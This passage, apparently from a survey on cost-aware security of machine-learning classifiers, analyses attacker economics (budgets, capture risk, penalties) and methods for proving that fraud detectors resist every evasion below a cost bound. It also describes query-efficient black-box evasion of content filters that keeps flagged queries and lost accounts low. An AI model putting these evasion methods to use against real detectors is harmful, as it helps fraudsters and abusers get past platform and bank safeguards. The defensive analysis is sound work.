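Lenin's worked example, a version of the software company's tree, shows how unlimited retries can affect a result. The prize is 1,101,000, and stealing the code costs the attacker only 0.2. One way to steal it requires the company's system to have a bug that the attacker can exploit. In the example, this has a 0.6% chance and costs nothing. Under the failure-free rules, it becomes a free step that always works, even though retrying can't create a bug in a system that doesn't have one.

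The company still counts as secure, because turning the stolen code into a product costs 2,111,111, including expected penalties. Without the penalties, the cost would be 1,111,111, and a prize 1% larger would make the attack profitable. The company's protection of its code contributes almost nothing to this result. If the analyst modeled the bug more realistically, the code might turn out to be harder to steal, but the analyst would have to justify the higher cost.

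### Does a limited budget bring false assurance back?

For a single step, a limited budget changes the verdict only if the attacker can't afford even one attempt. Lenin's formula for the best average profit shows why:

U = (P − C/p) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

where P is the prize and n is the number of attempts the attacker can afford. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt works. For one of the $10 steps, a $100 prize and a budget of $30, the profit falls from $66.67 to about $43.80. But the part in brackets is never zero once the attacker can afford an attempt, so some profit remains. The same is true when the attacker needs only one of two steps.

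When the attacker needs both steps, the budget limit can change whether the attack is profitable, because the money may run out after one step has worked. Lenin considers two steps that each cost €2 per attempt and work 30% of the time. With unlimited money, the attack pays if the prize is more than €13.33. Lenin's figures for limited budgets assume the attacker keeps trying the first step as long as there is money left for one attempt at the second. An attacker who can give up after a failure does better, as the last column shows.

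| Attempts the attacker can afford | Prize needed (Lenin's figures) | Prize needed if the attacker can give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €28.89 | €28.89 |
| 3 | €22.41 | €19.74 |
| 4 | €19.24 | €16.81 |
| 5 | €17.40 | €15.44 |
| 9 | €14.48 | €13.74 |
| No limit | €13.33 | €13.33 |

Assuming that the attacker has a limited budget can therefore give false assurance in two ways. First, the defender may set the budget too low. If the prize is €20 and the defender assumes that the attacker can afford two attempts, the system looks secure, but an attacker with money for four will make a profit. Second, even with the correct budget, the model may restrict the attacker's strategy. With a €20 prize and money for three attempts, the attack seems unprofitable on Lenin's figures. But an attacker who stops if the first attempt fails makes an average profit of about four cents, and even a profit that small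 changes the verdict.

Budgets also make the best strategy hard to work out. In one of Lenin's examples, the attacker needs only one of two steps to succeed to win €30. One costs €2 and works 30% of the time, and the other costs €3 and works 48% of the time. With €3, the attacker should start with the €3 step. With €4, the attacker should start with the €2 step, and with €5, the €3 step again.

### When do the costs of changed fields add up?

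The fraud detector doesn't come with an attack tree, but the same problem affects its cost function. Kireev and colleagues add up the prices of the changed fields:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + c₂(x₂, x′₂) + …

This is the rule for an AND, with one branch for each field that changes. Their search for attacks also changes one field at a time, so it can't represent a single purchase that changes two. For simplicity, they avoided fields that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent.

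Adding up the prices can overstate the cost if one purchase changes several fields. In the Twitter data, the attacker can buy accounts and interactions to change an account's age, likes and retweets. Buying an old account that already has popular tweets would change all three at once, possibly for less than the three separate prices. The same could happen with home loans, where a forged document costs $1,000. If a forger sells a complete false identity for $1,500 and it changes three such fields, adding the prices gives $3,000, twice the actual cost. An applicant who stands to gain $2,000 would then commit the fraud, although the lender expects it to lose the applicant money.

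Adding up the costs of separate steps can also underestimate the cost of the whole attack. For example, forged documents may have to agree with one another, which could make three of them cost more than three times as much as one. This error is safe because the sum is still a lower bound on the attacker's cost.

If the lender knows about the $1,500 false identity, it can divide that price among the three fields, at $500 each, as it would for any other shared step. But a single forged document then also appears to cost only $500. Alternatively, the lender can keep the original prices and add the false identity to the search as a separate move.

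A lender who suspects that such packages exist but can't list them all can count only the cost of the most expensive field that changes. The resulting bound holds as long as nothing that changes a field, whether sold alone or in a package, costs less than the price listed for that field. For the card payments, this lowers the bound on changing all three fields only slightly, from $20.30 to $20. For an applicant who needs three forged documents, it lowers the bound from $3,000 to $1,000.

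## What can an attacker expect to gain once failure and capture are counted?

A bank that has a lower bound on the cost of an attack still needs an estimate of the attacker's gain to compare it with. For the flagged $200 payment, the bank should count the full $200, even though the thief may end up with less, for example after reselling whatever the payment bought, because a safe estimate of the gain must not be too low. The estimate should be higher if success also brings the thief something else, such as proof that a stolen card works, which could raise the card's resale price.

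Gain minus cost is the attacker's profit only if the attack succeeds and the attacker isn't caught. In practice, many attacks fail and the police catch some attackers, which lowers the profit an attacker can expect. Leaving out these risks is cautious because it overestimates that profit, and a defender who includes them needs good evidence for the figures.

### Successes have to pay for failures

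Someone who lives off fraud has to cover the cost of every attempt with the money from the few that work. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, writes the condition for a criminal who wants money as

E{G} > C

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost. The average includes the attacks that fail and bring in nothing. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning whatever the attacker steals into money. If a successful attack is worth $200 and one attempt in 20 works, the average gain is $10, so the attacker has to spend less than $10 per attempt.

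Herley disputes the textbook assumption that an attacker keeps trying until something works. There were about two billion internet users when he wrote, so even if there had been two million criminals, each would have had 1,000 users to attack, and most users could never have faced such a persistent attacker. He also argues that attacks can't be free, because criminals would then run them against everyone all the time, and spam would swamp all other traffic. This is a good argument that costs are above zero, but it doesn't show how far above, so a bank can't use it to replace a zero in its price list.

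Some attackers meet the condition by making each attempt almost free. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost, as with phishing emails. If an email costs a hundredth of a cent to send, a $200 prize pays for two million. Other attacks, such as spying on someone's screen from nearby, cost about the same for every target. Herley thinks most types of attack are of this more expensive kind. Scalable attacks that reach millions of people also alert defenders and attract competitors.

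Better tools can make an attack scalable. Herley classed spear phishing, which uses personal details about each victim, as unscalable because someone had to research every target. Language models can now do much of the research and writing. Defenders who rely on an attack taking too much work should check from time to time whether it still does.

### Finding someone worth attacking

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to choose targets, and the profitable ones look much like the rest. Herley calls a target viable if attacking it would succeed and bring in enough money. In his example, 1 target in 10,000 is viable, and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed.

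In a population of one million, that makes 100 viable targets. To reach all of them and still succeed once in 20 attacks, the attacker can attack at most 2,000 people. The attacker therefore needs some visible sign, such as an occupation or a postal code, that all 100 viable targets have but only 2,000 people in the whole million have. That is 100% of the viable targets and 0.2% of the population, so the sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets as in the population as a whole. If T is the success rate the attacker needs and d is the share of targets that are viable, the general rule is

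T/d = 0.05/0.0001 = 500

A sign that only half of the viable targets have must meet the same standard. The attacker then finds 50 viable targets and can afford 1,000 attacks, so only 0.1% of the population can have the sign.

Signs this good are rare. Herley compares the problem with medical tests, which have decades of research behind them. By his figures, a mammogram is positive for about 94% of women who have breast cancer and 6.5% of those who don't, a ratio of about 14.5. An attacker with an equally good sign would find 94 of the 100 viable targets, but would also attack about 65,000 other people. At $10 an attack, the attacker would spend about $650,000 to win $18,800.

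One of Herley's illustrations overstates how hard it is for an attacker to find viable targets. He considers a sign that gives a 90% chance of finding a viable target when 1 in 100 is viable, and calculates that the chance falls to 0.09% when only 1 in 100,000 is. This assumes that the chance shrinks in proportion to the share of targets that are viable, which is roughly true only when the chance is already small. Bayes's theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still low but ten times higher, so a defender who used Herley's method would underestimate the attacker's chance.

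Defenders can make the search harder by adding decoys, such as fake bank accounts. If the bank in the example created 2,000 decoys with the same sign as the viable targets, the attacker's success rate would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40.

All this matters more for someone choosing which customers to rob than for the thief with the $200 payment, who already has a target and knows what it is worth.

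### Getting the money out

Stealing a password is often easier than profiting from it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and pass the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before payments start to bounce. Herley argues that the supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, and that this explains why stolen bank logins reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

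Other ways of making money also seemed to pay poorly at the time. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, and its owners apparently earned $2.7 million from it. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand machines to have their software installed on other people's computers in developed countries.

The account balance is a safer upper bound for the bank to use on the gain than the resale price of a stolen login. The resale price is too low because whoever buys the login expects to make more from it than they paid. A thief who already has money mules could take most of what is in the account.

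### An average can hide a valuable target

Suppose 999 customers have $10 each in their accounts and one has $5,000. The average is $14.99, so an attacker who spends $20 per account and picks customers at random can expect to lose money. An attacker who knows which customer has the $5,000 will make $4,980. Herley's condition shows that the first attacker can't stay in business, but it doesn't protect the customer with $5,000 from the second.

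Real losses are spread out like this too. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates from its crime survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, about 3 million of which cost the victim money. Of those losses, 70% were under £250 and 1% were £10,000 or more. The largest 1% therefore totalled at least £300 million, while the smallest 70% totalled less than £525 million. Victims' losses don't exactly match criminals' gains, but a bank that assumed the average loss for every customer would badly underestimate how much a thief could gain from some of them.

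Herley advises people in an identifiable group of profitable targets to spend extra on defense, but considers the spending hard to justify when nobody can identify such a group. This makes sense as advice for the public as a whole. A single bank has to be more careful, since a dishonest employee may be able to identify profitable customers whom outsiders can't. The bank can avoid the problem by estimating the attacker's gain separately for each account or payment.

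### Adding the chance of getting caught

Kireev and colleagues suggest accounting for detection by reducing the attacker's gain. The attacker estimates the chance of detection, perhaps from public statistics, and subtracts the expected loss.

Buldas and colleagues had already worked out a more detailed version, in which an attack can end in four ways. The table applies it to a thief who buys a new card and a new email address for $20.20 to get the $200 payment through. The $1,000 penalty is invented.

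| Does the attack work? | Is the thief caught? | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Gains − Costs | +$179.80 |
| Yes | Yes | Gains − Costs − Penalty | −$820.20 |
| No | No | −Costs | −$20.20 |
| No | Yes | −Costs − Penalty | −$1,020.20 |

Let p be the chance that the attack works. Let π be the expected penalty after a success, which is the chance of getting caught times the penalty, and let π⁻ be the expected penalty after a failure. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

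Outcome = −Costs + p(Gains − π) − (1 − p)π⁻

The two expected penalties can be very different. In an example from Buldas and colleagues, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of winning $150,000. A successful attacker has a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, and an unsuccessful one has a 10% chance of a $10,000 penalty. So π is $2,000, π⁻ is $1,000, and the outcome is

−14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000 = −$100

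Without the penalties, the attacker would make $1,000 on average. Most of the difference comes from the smaller penalty, because the attack usually fails and failed attackers are more likely to get caught. The result is also fragile, since the attack would be profitable on average if the prize were worth just over $151,000.

For the thief, suppose that the attack works half the time and that the chance of getting caught, q, is the same whether it works or not. Then

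Outcome = −20.20 + 0.5 × 200 − 1,000q = 79.80 − 1,000q

On average, the thief loses $20.20 with a 10% chance of capture and makes $59.80 with a 2% chance. The thief breaks even when 1,000q equals 79.80, so q is 7.98%. A thief who wants an average profit of at least $50 would attack only if the chance of capture were about 3% or less.

A bank that assumed a 10% chance of capture when the true chance was 2% would wrongly conclude that no attacker would target this payment. The chance of capture and the penalty therefore need lower bounds, and zero is the safe default for both. The chance of success needs an upper bound, and the safe default is 1. With these values, the formula reduces to gains minus costs, which is the utility Kireev and colleagues started with.

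It is always safe to assume that the attack will succeed, even though a successful attacker could face a much larger penalty than an unsuccessful one. The attacker's expected profit changes linearly with p, the probability of success, and can't be positive when p is 0. If it isn't positive when p is 1 either, it can't be positive for any value in between.

Buldas and colleagues also assume that an attacker who gets caught keeps the gain, and they leave the alternative to later research. This simplification is safe because having to return the gain would only make the attack less profitable. If the thief had to return the $200 after getting caught, the outcome would be 79.80 − 1,100q, and the break-even chance would fall to about 7.3%.

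### Blocked attacks and punished attackers

A bank that refuses a payment stops the attack but may not harm the thief further. The refusal lowers p, the chance of success. The penalty should include only the thief's additional losses, such as a fine.

A bank that mixes these up can count blocked payments twice. Suppose the bank blocks half of all fraudulent $60 payments and never catches anyone. It can subtract the expected loss of $30 from the gain, as Kireev and colleagues suggest, or it can multiply the gain by p = 0.5. Either way, the average gain is $30, and the attacker makes a profit of $9.80 after $20.20 in costs. If the bank subtracts the loss and then also multiplies by p, the average gain comes to $15, and the attacker appears to lose $5.20.

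The cost function can lead to the same mistake. An expert may have given a change a high cost because it attracts attention, as Chen and colleagues recommend for their rankings. Subtracting a penalty for that attention would then count it twice. The market price of a stolen card doesn't cause this problem. Part of that price may compensate the dealer for risking arrest, but the thief who uses the card takes a separate risk.

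Double counting can also inflate the value of a defense. CREATE, a research center at the University of Southern California, describes a framework that separates three benefits of a countermeasure: fewer people attack, fewer attacks get through, and those that do cause less damage. Suppose a bank faces 100 frauds a year that cost it $200 each. A new detector deters half of the thieves and blocks half of the remaining 50 attacks. Losses fall from $20,000 to $5,000, a saving of $15,000. Crediting the detector with $10,000 for deterrence and another $10,000 for blocking half of the original 100 attacks would put the saving at $20,000, the bank's entire loss from fraud.

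### Trying again after getting caught

If the thief buys another card and email address after each failure, the $200 payment takes an average of two attempts to get through. With a 2% chance of capture, each attempt costs $40.20 on average, including the expected penalty. Success therefore costs an average of $80.40 and leaves an average profit of $119.60, twice as much as a single attempt. The break-even chance of capture is still about 8%, because repeating an attempt that loses money on average doesn't make it profitable.

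In this calculation, the thief can carry on after getting caught, as in Lenin's model of retries. Lenin argues that models in which capture ends the attack don't give a reliable upper bound on attackers' profits unless the penalties in those models include the profits that a caught attacker gives up.

Whether an attack is profitable can depend on whether capture ends it. Suppose an attacker must complete two steps to win $85. Each attempt at a step costs $20, works 50% of the time and gets the attacker caught 10% of the time, and there is no fine. If the attacker can continue after being caught, each step costs an average of $40, leaving an average profit of $5.

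If capture ends the attack, the attacker completes a step five times out of six and spends an average of $33.33 on it. After finishing the first step, the attacker can expect

5/6 × $85 − $33.33 = $37.50

from the second. Before the first step, the attacker can expect

5/6 × $37.50 − $33.33 = −$2.08

The model that treats capture as the end of the attack therefore predicts that nobody will attack, even though someone who ignores a warning or switches to another account profits.

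Lenin also points out that the chance of detection grows as an attacker repeats failed steps, so a real attacker would give up at some point. But crime can be profitable even when the attacker is likely to get caught eventually. A thief who makes 50 separate attempts, each with a 2% chance of capture, has about a 64% chance of getting caught at least once. If the thief can keep going after each $1,000 penalty, the 50 attempts together still bring in an average profit of $2,990.

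### How likely is punishment?

Deterring the thief in the example would take about an 8% chance of punishment per attempt, which would be high even for much more serious crimes. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, police had closed only 12.0% of offenses involving a firearm with a charge or court summons by the end of the year.

Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports an analysis of official data for England and Wales by the law firm Forbes Solicitors. Fraud and computer misuse offenses rose by 88% over five years, while staff in police cyber and economic crime teams rose by 31%. Each full-time employee averaged 448 offenses last year, or roughly two every working day, up from about 311 in 2020. This workload makes an 8% chance of capture per attempt hard to believe, although it doesn't measure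 that chance directly.

Even a reliable charge rate for fraud would be an average over all offenders, not a lower bound on a particular attacker's risk. A careful thief in another country may run a much smaller risk than a careless one nearby. Official rates also count only offenses the police know about.

A rate per offense can also make the risk look too small. If the police catch a fraudster after 100 frauds and charge them with only one, the charge rate is 1%, even though they caught the fraudster. The formula should use the expected penalty per attack, which is $10 if the fraudster pays $1,000 in total.

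The thief's decision depends on what the thief believes the chance of capture is. If the real chance is 10% but the thief thinks it is 2%, the thief expects to make $59.80 and attacks, even though such attacks lose the thief $20.20 on average. The bank still loses the money. A bank relying on deterrence therefore needs evidence of what thieves believe, which police statistics can't provide.

### Attackers who like taking risks

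Averages are a good guide to behavior only for people who don't mind risk. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, offers a more general theory. A person commits an offense if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. (Utility here means how much the person values the result, not gain minus cost.) If Y is the income from the offense, F the penalty and q the chance of conviction, the expected utility is

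EU = q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U(Y) is how much the person values an income of Y.

An 8% chance of a $1,000 penalty and a 4% chance of a $2,000 penalty both cost $80 on average. They equally deter someone who is neutral about risk. The rarer, larger penalty is more of a deterrent to someone who dislikes risk and less of one to someone who enjoys it. People who enjoy risk therefore respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the penalty.

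Becker thought this described real offenders, citing studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes across US states. States with higher chances of conviction and harsher punishments had fewer offenses, and the chance of conviction usually mattered more. This is evidence that the risk of punishment deters some crime, but comparisons between states can't establish causation. High crime may itself lower the chance of conviction by overwhelming police and courts. The studies also covered crimes such as burglary and robbery in the 1960s, when offenders could not commit them from another continent.

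A thief who enjoys risk may attack even when attacking loses money on average. Suppose a thief has $2,000 and values any amount of money at its square, so that having twice as much is four times as good. Not attacking is worth 2,000², or 4,000,000. Attacking with a 10% chance of capture loses $20.20 on average, but this thief still prefers it because the average of the squares is about 4,019,600. Squaring makes the possible winnings count for more than the possible losses.

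Comparing the full gain with the cost alone avoids this problem, because it gives the thief's best possible result rather than an average. If even that result is a loss, a thief who loves risk still has nothing to win.

The size of the penalty also depends on the thief. A thief who owns only $300 can lose at most $300 to a $1,000 fine, unless prison or some other punishment takes its place. At a 10% chance of capture, that thief's expected penalty is $30 instead of $100, and the attack's expected profit is $49.80. Becker measures the cost of prison as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value they place on their freedom, so the same sentence costs more for someone with a good job. A lower bound on the penalty has to hold for the thief with the least to lose.

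### Accounts lost during the search

Detection can cost an attacker something without any involvement from the police. To find a change that works, the attacker usually has to send the classifier many test inputs, and some of them will set off an alarm. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the total cost of a search as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

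Here, Q_total is the number of test inputs, or queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad. Each query costs a small amount, c₀, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged because it may get the attacker's account suspended.

Earlier attacks kept down the total number of queries without limiting how many were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of these attacks' queries were flagged, because of how the attacks search. Suppose an attacker who wants to post a forbidden picture has an altered version that passes the filter but looks too different from the original. The attacker divides the path between the two into 1,000 steps and looks for the step closest to the original that still passes. Repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. Moving one step at a time from the altered version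 may take hundreds of queries, but the search stops at the first flag.

The researchers tested the cautious approach on a commercial filter for sexual images. An existing attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the cautious version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If the attacker drops each account at that point, the cautious attack uses 12 accounts and the original uses 25. If the attacker instead waits out the day and continues to ten violations, when Facebook imposes a 30-day restriction, the cautious attack uses eight accounts and the original uses 18.

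These losses may cost the attacker very little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that ready-made Instagram accounts cost 0.8 euro cents each on average. At that price, 12 accounts would cost about 10 cents and 25 would cost 20. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that attackers with several accounts can get around defenses that watch one account at a time. A defender can instead look for similar queries across accounts, but may then flag harmless queries, such as a series of stills from a security camera.

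Queries that pass the filter can also increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) estimates that the most cautious attacks make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account each time they reached the limit would need about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries. An attacker willing to take about six weeks could make the same million posts from ten accounts.

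Salmani and colleagues designed a search that accounts for the costs of both flagged and unflagged queries. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point one-tenth of the way from the safe end of the range instead of halfway. This change and a similar one to another part of the attack cut the total cost by up to 40% in some settings. A defender who measures how many accounts one search method uses up can't treat that number as the minimum an attacker needs, because someone may find a method that uses fewer.

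Platforms can make accounts more expensive for attackers. In an example from *Identity Amortization* (2026), an attacker who needs 60 accounts saves money by registering several with each phone number, using only 12 SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number removes the saving and raises the attacker's cost to $8.74, while an ordinary user still pays roughly 15 cents for one account. Running more accounts may also increase the risk of detection. Selvam and colleagues suggest that hiding a large coordinated group could make costs rise faster than the number of accounts, although bulk discounts on phone numbers would have the opposite effect.

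A flagged payment could hurt a thief more than losing a social media account would, because the bank can block the card. But a thief may find a change that keeps the payment from being flagged on the first try, or copy one from somebody else, so the bank can't count on flagging any payments before the attack succeeds.

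## How can a defender show that a model withstands every attack below the bound?

A bank can use safe estimates of a thief's costs and gains to decide which attacks to prepare for, but the estimates don't show whether its detector stops them. To show that nobody with less than $20 can get a particular payment through, the bank has to prove that the detector flags every version of the payment that costs less than $20 to produce. Testing some of these versions isn't enough, because the detector might miss one that wasn't tested, so the bank needs a method that covers all of them.

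### Why failed attacks prove so little

If an attack succeeds at $30, the cheapest successful attack costs at most $30. But a thousand failed attempts don't prove that the model withstands every attack below the bound, because a better tester may still succeed.

In research on tabular data, much of the apparent robustness of some models came from the weakness of the attack used to test them. Some researchers used software to learn rules about which values can occur together, and required altered records to obey them. Their attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time, and they argued that the rules made models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues combined the same kind of rules with a stronger attack and succeeded 87.6% of the time.

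If a payment has three changeable fields, the bank can run its detector on every possible version of it. With 3 device types, 60 email domains and 5 card types, there are 3 × 60 × 5 = 900 versions, including the original. To cover every thief with less than $20, the bank only needs to check the 180 versions that keep the original card type.

Such a proof covers only one payment, and the next thief will start from a different one. If the bank runs the full check on 1,000 randomly chosen frauds and finds that none can be successfully altered, it can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such frauds can be. This estimate holds only while new frauds resemble the old ones.

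### Searching in order of price

With more fields, the bank needs a more efficient search. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats evasion as a search over a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a version of the input that the attacker can produce, and each link is a change with a cost. Kireev and colleagues use the same approach, and each of their links changes one field.

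Uniform-cost search always finds the cheapest evasion if it has time to finish. For the card payment, it works as follows.

1. Start with the original payment, at a cost of zero.
2. List every payment that one change can produce, with its total cost.
3. Take the cheapest unchecked payment on the list and run the detector on it.
4. If the detector lets it through, stop. Otherwise, add the payments that one more change can produce, and go back to step 3.

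At the prices used so far, the search tries new devices at $0.10, new email domains at $0.20 and both together at $0.30 before it tries any new card. Because every change costs something, any attack the search hasn't checked costs at least as much as the last one it checked, so the first successful attack it finds is the cheapest. If the search stops at $20 without a success, the bank has still proved that the cheapest attack costs at least $20.

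Each extra field multiplies the number of versions. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a bot detector that uses two features of a Twitter account, each of which can go up or down by one. That gives four possible changes at each step, so they put a 30-step search at 4³⁰ points, which would take 36 years at a billionth of a second each. That figure is too high because 4³⁰ counts routes through the graph, and many routes lead to the same account. If each feature can move up to 30 steps in either direction, it has 61 possible values, so there are only 61² = 3,721 accounts to check. With ten such features, though, there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts, which would take about 23 years to check at the same speed.

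A faster method, called A\*, also estimates the cost still to come. It ranks each version x′ by

(cost of reaching x′) + h(x′)

where h(x′) must never exceed the true cost of getting from x′ past the classifier. This is another lower bound, and it is safe for a similar reason. An estimate that is too low can waste time on a poor route, but it can't make the search miss the cheapest attack.

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff. For such a classifier, h(x′) can be the distance from x′ to the nearest point where the label changes, even if no real account could exist there. Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a linear bot detector, using the number of changes as the cost. A\* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, and evading the detector took an average of 2.2 changes.

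Multiplying h by a number greater than 1 speeds up the search further and weakens the guarantee by a known amount. With a multiplier of 5, the search may return an attack that costs up to five times the minimum. If it returns one at $50, the bank can claim that every attack costs at least $10. In the bot experiments, this multiplier made the search about a thousand times faster, and every attack it found in the basic task was the cheapest. The bank could still claim only the $10 minimum, because the search isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest attack on another payment.

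A result for one model doesn't apply to another. When the researchers tried the cheapest evasions of their linear detector on four other models trained on the same data, between 38% and 74% of the evasions worked. A bank that retrains its detector has to run the search again, because the new version may be cheaper to evade.

### When a fast search overpays

An attacker only needs an attack that is cheap enough, not the cheapest one, so Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search. At each step, it picks the change that moves the classifier's score furthest toward the attacker's goal per dollar, and it never goes back to try a different change. On average, its attacks cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest ones, which were found by uniform-cost search. The median ratio was 1, so at least half were as cheap as possible or nearly so, but some cost more than 100 times the minimum.

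Greedy search can greatly overestimate the cost of the cheapest attack when cheap changes work only in combination. Suppose a payment would pass with either a new card or both a new device and a new email domain, but changing only the device or only the email domain doesn't affect its score. Greedy search assigns each of those two changes a value of zero, so it selects the $20 card, even though the new device and email domain together cost $0.30.

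At the card-fraud prices, a ratio above 100 can arise only when a new device or a new email domain would have been enough but the search returned an attack that included buying a card. All three changes together cost $20.30, so the cheapest attack must have cost less than $0.21. A bank that relied on this result would believe that the thief needed $20 when 10 or 20 cents was enough. Dividing the result by the average ratio of 1.8 wouldn't fix this. Greedy search is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't give a lower bound.

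### Gaps in the grid

Even uniform-cost search can miss the cheapest attack if it searches numerical fields on a coarse grid.

Suppose a $200 payment passes if the thief uses a new card and a new device, which costs $20.10. It also passes with only a new device if the thief cuts the amount by at least $18, which brings the cost to $18.10. If the grid contains only multiples of $50, the smallest available cut is $50, and the second attack appears to cost $50.10. The search then reports a minimum of $20.10, even though a thief with $19 can afford the second attack.

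The bank can avoid this by using ranges of values instead of single points. It assigns each range the cost of the cheapest value in it, and counts the range as a success for the attacker if any value in it would pass. This may produce false alarms, but it can't miss an attack.

Kulynych and colleagues did something similar in an experiment with dollar costs. Their bot detector sorted each number into one of 20 ranges and ignored differences within a range. They priced each change at the cost of the smallest purchase that would reach the new range. The attacker could buy tweets and replies at $2 each, and likes and retweets at $0.025 each.

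Of the 41 accounts that the detector had labeled as bots, 70% could evade it with these purchases. The cheapest evasion cost $35.70 on average, ranging from $0.02 to $281.60 across accounts. Only 19% of the accounts could get the detector to be at least 75% confident that they were human, at an average cost of $57.60. For the rest, the search established that no combination of these purchases would work. The $35.70 average would be a poor basis for a security claim, since an attacker who starts with the right account can evade the detector for $0.02.

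### Exact solvers for decision trees

Many fraud detectors are built from decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is below $182, and outputs a score. An ensemble combines the scores of many trees.

An ensemble's score changes only when a field crosses one of the cutoffs in these tests. If the trees test the amount at $50, $182 and $400, every amount from $182 up to $400 gives the same result, so the bank has only four ranges to check. A grid based on the cutoffs therefore covers every possible input. But if each of the 28 changeable fields in the home-loan data had four ranges, the grid would have 4²⁸ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

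Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the best evasion without checking every combination. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In outline:

- Each test in the trees becomes an unknown that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no.
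- The answers must be consistent. An amount below $50, for example, is also below $182.
- The input must reach exactly one end point in each tree.
- The combined score must give the label that the attacker wants.
- Subject to all this, the solver makes the total change as small as possible.

A solver for such problems splits them into cases and drops a case once it proves that nothing in it beats the best attack found so far. If the solver proves that no solution exists, then no attack exists. If it runs out of time, it can usually still report a lower bound on the minimum, which may be all the bank needs.

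Kantchelian and colleagues used the method to look for the nearest evading input, but it can also minimize an attacker's cost, if that cost is a weighted sum of the changes. Chen and colleagues minimized such a cost, with different weights for raising and lowering a feature. They note that the solver can take up to an hour to find one attack, depending on the model's size.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measured how long exact checks take on six datasets, including the card-fraud data. For the final models, checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. The time rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with the depth and number of the trees. Using a tenth as many trees made the checks 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

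The type of ensemble also affected how long the check took. Most random forests, whose trees are trained separately, took about ten times as long to check as ordinary boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A bank that wants a proof therefore has a reason to consider how easy a model is to check before choosing it. It can also save time by checking only whether any attack exists below its bound, which Gerlach and colleagues describe as potentially much easier than finding the cheapest attack.

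No known method is fast for every ensemble, because the general problem is NP-hard, like finding the cheapest attack in an attack tree with shared steps. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this difficulty by restricting the model, pruning an ordinary ensemble until the cutoffs for the same field in different trees are far apart. If an attacker can change the payment amount by at most $10, those cutoffs must be more than $20 apart, so that no payment is within $10 of two of them. Each field can then help the attacker in only one tree, so software can analyze the trees separately and combine the results quickly. In the paper's experiments, these ensembles lost a limited amount of accuracy and were usually more robust. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies the idea to boosted trees.

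Spacing out the cutoffs works well against an attacker who can only change a number slightly. It helps much less with a field like the device type, which an attacker can set to any value for ten cents.

Two other papers, *Treant* (2019) and *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), describe attackers in terms closer to prices, with a budget and a list of rules. A rule might let the attacker change a feature whose value is between a and b by a certain amount at a price of k, and the attacker can keep applying rules until the budget runs out. In an example from the 2020 paper, an attacker with a budget of 10 spends 5 to change an input from (6, 8) to (5, 8), which reverses the tree's decision. Rules like these let the price depend on the input's starting values, but training against them can be slow. When Gerlach and colleagues tried Treant, training took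 about 48 minutes on a dataset of 351 records and did not finish on the card-fraud data within the 48-hour limit.

### Training against priced attacks

A solver can expose a weak model but can't improve it. The usual way to make a model harder to evade is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered records as well as ordinary ones. Kireev and colleagues adapted it to prices by solving

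min over θ of max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to c̄(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change, f_θ for the model's output, y for the correct label and ℓ for the loss. The simplified cost c̄ never exceeds the assumed cost. Under c̄, every switch in a categorical field has the same cost as the least costly switch available.

For each batch of training records, the software does the following.

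1. It changes each record slightly in the direction that increases the loss.
2. If the change exceeds the budget, it moves the record back to the nearest point the attacker can afford.
3. It repeats these two steps 20 times.
4. It adjusts the model to do better on the altered records.

To prepare for utility-bounded attackers, the software sets each record's budget to the gain minus the margin, or to zero if the margin is larger.

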